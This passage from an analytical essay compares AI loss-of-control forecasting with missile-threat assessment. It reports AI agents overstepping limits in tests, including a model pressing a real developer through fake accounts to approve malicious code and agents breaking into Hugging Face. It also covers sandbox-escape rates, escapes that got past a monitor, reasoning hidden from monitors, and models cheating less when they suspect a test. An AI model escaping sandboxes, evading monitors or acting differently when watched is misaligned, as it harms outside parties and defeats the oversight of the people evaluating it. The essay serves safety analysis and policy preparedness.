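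RAND rehearsed one such crisis in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise, each with different participants. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers for two hours, with no preparation. They first heard about a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to trace. About a week later in the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computer networks for unknown reasons.

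Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and these responses were incompatible. They therefore put great weight on tracing the attack quickly. Many thought that if a rogue AI had already spread as far as the scenario described, an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted the government to have three things ready beforehand:

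- People who could analyse an unfamiliar AI at speed. Most such experts work for private companies, and much of the information would have to come from the owners of the affected networks.
- Secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure.
- A plan for finding compromised systems, including robots, tracking them and shutting them down.

RAND wrote the rogue agents into the script, so the exercise is not evidence that any will appear. Its pessimism about responding to them also comes partly from the script, in which the agents spread widely before anyone identified them. The finding about the lack of preparation is better supported. Faster tracing and backup systems would also help against a Chinese cyberattack, so the case for them does not depend on how likely rogue agents are.

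Jen Easterly, who led the US cyber-defence agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, wanted officials to think through such possibilities every week. Her August 2026 article in the Oman Observer, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, proposes a council of AI companies and intelligence officials. The council would look for the "most dangerous plausible story" behind recent incidents and decide what to do if that story were true. Easterly wrote that this did not require believing that catastrophe was likely. The council would also have to set out the evidence against each story and the gaps in its own knowledge. Doing the same might have helped the analysts who assessed Iraq in 2002.

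### Degrees of lost control

People who warn of "loss of control" can mean very different events. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a 2025 review from the AI testing group Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from other writers, including Carlsmith and Kokotajlo, on scales of severity and persistence. Severity combines how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun. The researchers derived three degrees of loss of control from these scenarios.

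| Degree | What happens |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain and too small to count as a national-level event in US risk planning |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, which people can stop only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction |

The definition of loss of control matters as much as the choice between 48 and 50 states did for missiles. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers any AI that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, counts only cases where people have no clear path to regaining control. An incident could easily meet the bill's definition without coming close to meeting the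 report's.

Stix and colleagues declined to estimate how likely any scenario was, but they argued that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They expected competition to push companies and governments to use AI in more critical places and give it more freedom, until it has enough access to cause a disaster. Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then cause one. This is plausible, but only because the claim has no time limit. A danger with a 1 percent chance of occurring each year has a 63 percent chance of occurring within a century. The lack of a time limit also means that no period without a disaster can count for much against the claim.

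Their practical advice doesn't depend on predicting a date. They thought researchers understood the relevant capabilities and propensities too poorly to base policy on them, so they focused on what an operator can control: where an AI works, what it can access and what it has permission to do. For example, a hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' records can deny it permission to change them.

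*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has more than 90 named contributors, including Stix, Narayanan and Kapoor. It treats capability as only one condition for losing control. An AI would also need a propensity to use its abilities against the people overseeing it, and a setting that allowed it to do so.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that current systems lacked the abilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, according to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the same name. These abilities include evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report also found that experts differed widely on how likely a loss of control was. Its contributors, like the nine members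 of the Rumsfeld Commission, could agree on what was possible without agreeing on how likely it was.

### From "can it escape" to "will it?"

The international report came out in February 2026. That summer, AI agents caused real trouble during safety tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had left the internet connected, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious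 code.

In a separate incident, OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions there. According to Easterly, OpenAI did not realise for several days that its own agents were responsible. Both incidents fit the senators' definition of loss of control, but neither fits the international report's definition, because people still had ways to stop the agents.

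In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", from "very low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

Such ratings depend on both capability and propensity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the company thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. These barriers could fail together, because a model that recognises tests might hide both its capabilities and its propensities. Anthropic lists unnoticed test awareness among the limitations of its argument. The verbal ratings also leave readers to guess at the odds, the problem that Sherman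 Kent found with "a serious possibility" in 1951.

Anthropic has also tried to measure propensity directly. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described the aim as moving from "can it escape" to "will it?" An AI agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files and networks it can use. Siren gives the agent a routine job in a deliberately weak sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell the agent to leave or permit it to use what is outside. The test covers more than 1,700 scenarios, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

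Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside a weakened sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 percent. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

杨 reported that Mythos 5 used outside resources without reasonable authorisation in 25.8 percent of scenarios, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 percent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. But those newer models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. An estimate of how often they misbehave therefore depends on whether it counts all cases of reaching or trying to reach outside the sandbox, or only unauthorised use of outside resources.

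Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, so none of these figures is the chance of misbehaviour in ordinary use. Even a very low rate can matter when people use a model constantly. If a model did something dangerous in one task out of a million and handled 100 million tasks a day (both figures are invented), it would do so 100 times a day.

AISI ran a test that separates willingness from skill. Its researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. When it did try to leave the weakest sandbox, it got out without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. If every run without a refusal counts as an attempt, then

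P(undetected escape) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) = 0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16 percent

The earlier formula for the chance of a missile by 2010 had the same form, but missile analysts had to guess both numbers. The AISI figures come from a pre-release model without its usual safeguards, so they too are of little use for estimating the odds in ordinary use. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

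### When a model suspects a test

AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96 percent of the institute's test runs, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation.

Testers can predict how a model will behave elsewhere only if it behaves the same way there as it does in tests. Suppose they run a model 1,000 times and see no misbehaviour. Normally they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of misbehaviour was below about 0.3 percent. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, it may have behaved well for that reason. Only the other 40 runs show how it acts when it does not suspect a test, and with the same confidence, 40 clean runs can rule out only rates above about 7 percent.

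That is the pessimistic reading. A model can consider whether it is being tested and then do what it would have done anyway. It may also suspect that real work is a test, and behave well for that reason.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice put two of Anthropic's models in an environment where they could cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the instructions began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark, it cheated in 7 percent. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice called the findings very tentative.

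Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

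It is not obvious whether models behave better or worse when they believe they are being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's summer incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Believing it was in a test may therefore have made the model behave worse. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning includes the belief that nothing is real.

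According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated. Both explanations may be partly right. The benchmark sentence lowered Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. If suspicion of being tested lowered Mythos 5.2's rate by the same factor, to the observed 3.1 percent, the underlying rate would be about 15 percent. That would still be well below Mythos 5's 39 percent, provided suspicion had little effect on the older model. The factor comes from a different test, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that awareness of evaluation need not account for the whole improvement.

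### How AI resembles a missile programme

None of these assessments is modeled on the missile disputes, so the comparison that follows is an inference from the two records. The closest comparison in the sources is Easterly's, between AI incidents and the warnings before September 11.

Like the inputs that the Rumsfeld Commission studied, AI's inputs, such as chips, electricity and the size of training runs, give early notice of what future systems may be able to do. Their purpose is as ambiguous as that of a tunnel in North Korea, since the same data centre can train a medical assistant or a hacking agent. They also reveal almost nothing about propensity, or what a system tends to do. To assess propensity, testers need the system's outputs, and outsiders depend on the developer to let them test a model before release or to publish its own results.

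In both fields, finding no sign of a threat is less reassuring when the threat could be hidden. A government hides a missile programme from foreigners, but an AI's own developer may be unable to see what it is doing. Companies often use one AI to check another's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, and did so without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, 凤凰网 reported. The more a model can work out without writing it down, the less a monitor learns from a transcript that looks innocent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

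Analysts made the opposite mistake about Iraq when they took failed searches as proof of how well it could hide weapons. Testers would repeat that mistake if they treated an AI's good behaviour as a sign of cunning.

Missiles and AI could also each lead to disaster by several routes that share steps. Every route RAND examined requires an AI that aims to cause human extinction, conceals its purpose and can survive without people. If the chance of all three were 2 percent (an invented figure), adding more routes with the same requirements could not raise the total chance of extinction by these routes above 2 percent. A takeover that stopped short of extinction would have fewer requirements, because an AI would not need to survive without people if it could keep them working for it.

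The case for preparing early is also similar. In RAND's exercise, the government had about a week between the cyberattack and learning its cause. If backup communications took three years to build (another invented figure), a government that waited for the attack before starting work would lack them for nearly three years. As with missile defence, officials can identify the gap without knowing the odds, but they need some idea of them to decide how much to spend on closing it.

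### Where the comparison fails

In 1998, Iran already had engineers, factories and a record that analysts could study, whereas the AI that most worries forecasters may not exist yet. Testers can run an existing model through more than 1,700 scenarios, so they know far more about it than missile analysts knew about the No Dong. But that knowledge may not apply to the next model. Anthropic concedes in its risk report that the relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

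AI developers can also change their models' propensities, whereas American officials could not change Kim Jong Un's. When Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits to its models and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission, the models reached outside it 68 to 96 percent less often, according to 杨. Adding a tool for reporting security holes and an automatic check on each command cut misuse to zero in five models and to 0.1 percent in Mythos 5. A likelihood estimate for AI is therefore partly a forecast of what developers will do, and a high estimate could prompt work that makes it wrong. But training that rewards good behaviour in tests might teach a model to recognise tests, and 杨 reported that Anthropic had not fully established why its newer models had improved.

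The last difference is that an AI takeover may not start with a decision by anyone. The commission's five years did, though that decision was hard to date. An AI system could acquire dangerous goals gradually in training without its makers noticing, or society could drift over many years into the condition Apollo describes, in which AI has enough access to cause a disaster. But companies and governments make some relevant decisions that outsiders could date, such as letting AI agents run research without human review or giving them control of a power grid. A conditional timeline that started from one of those decisions would be easier to check than the commission's.
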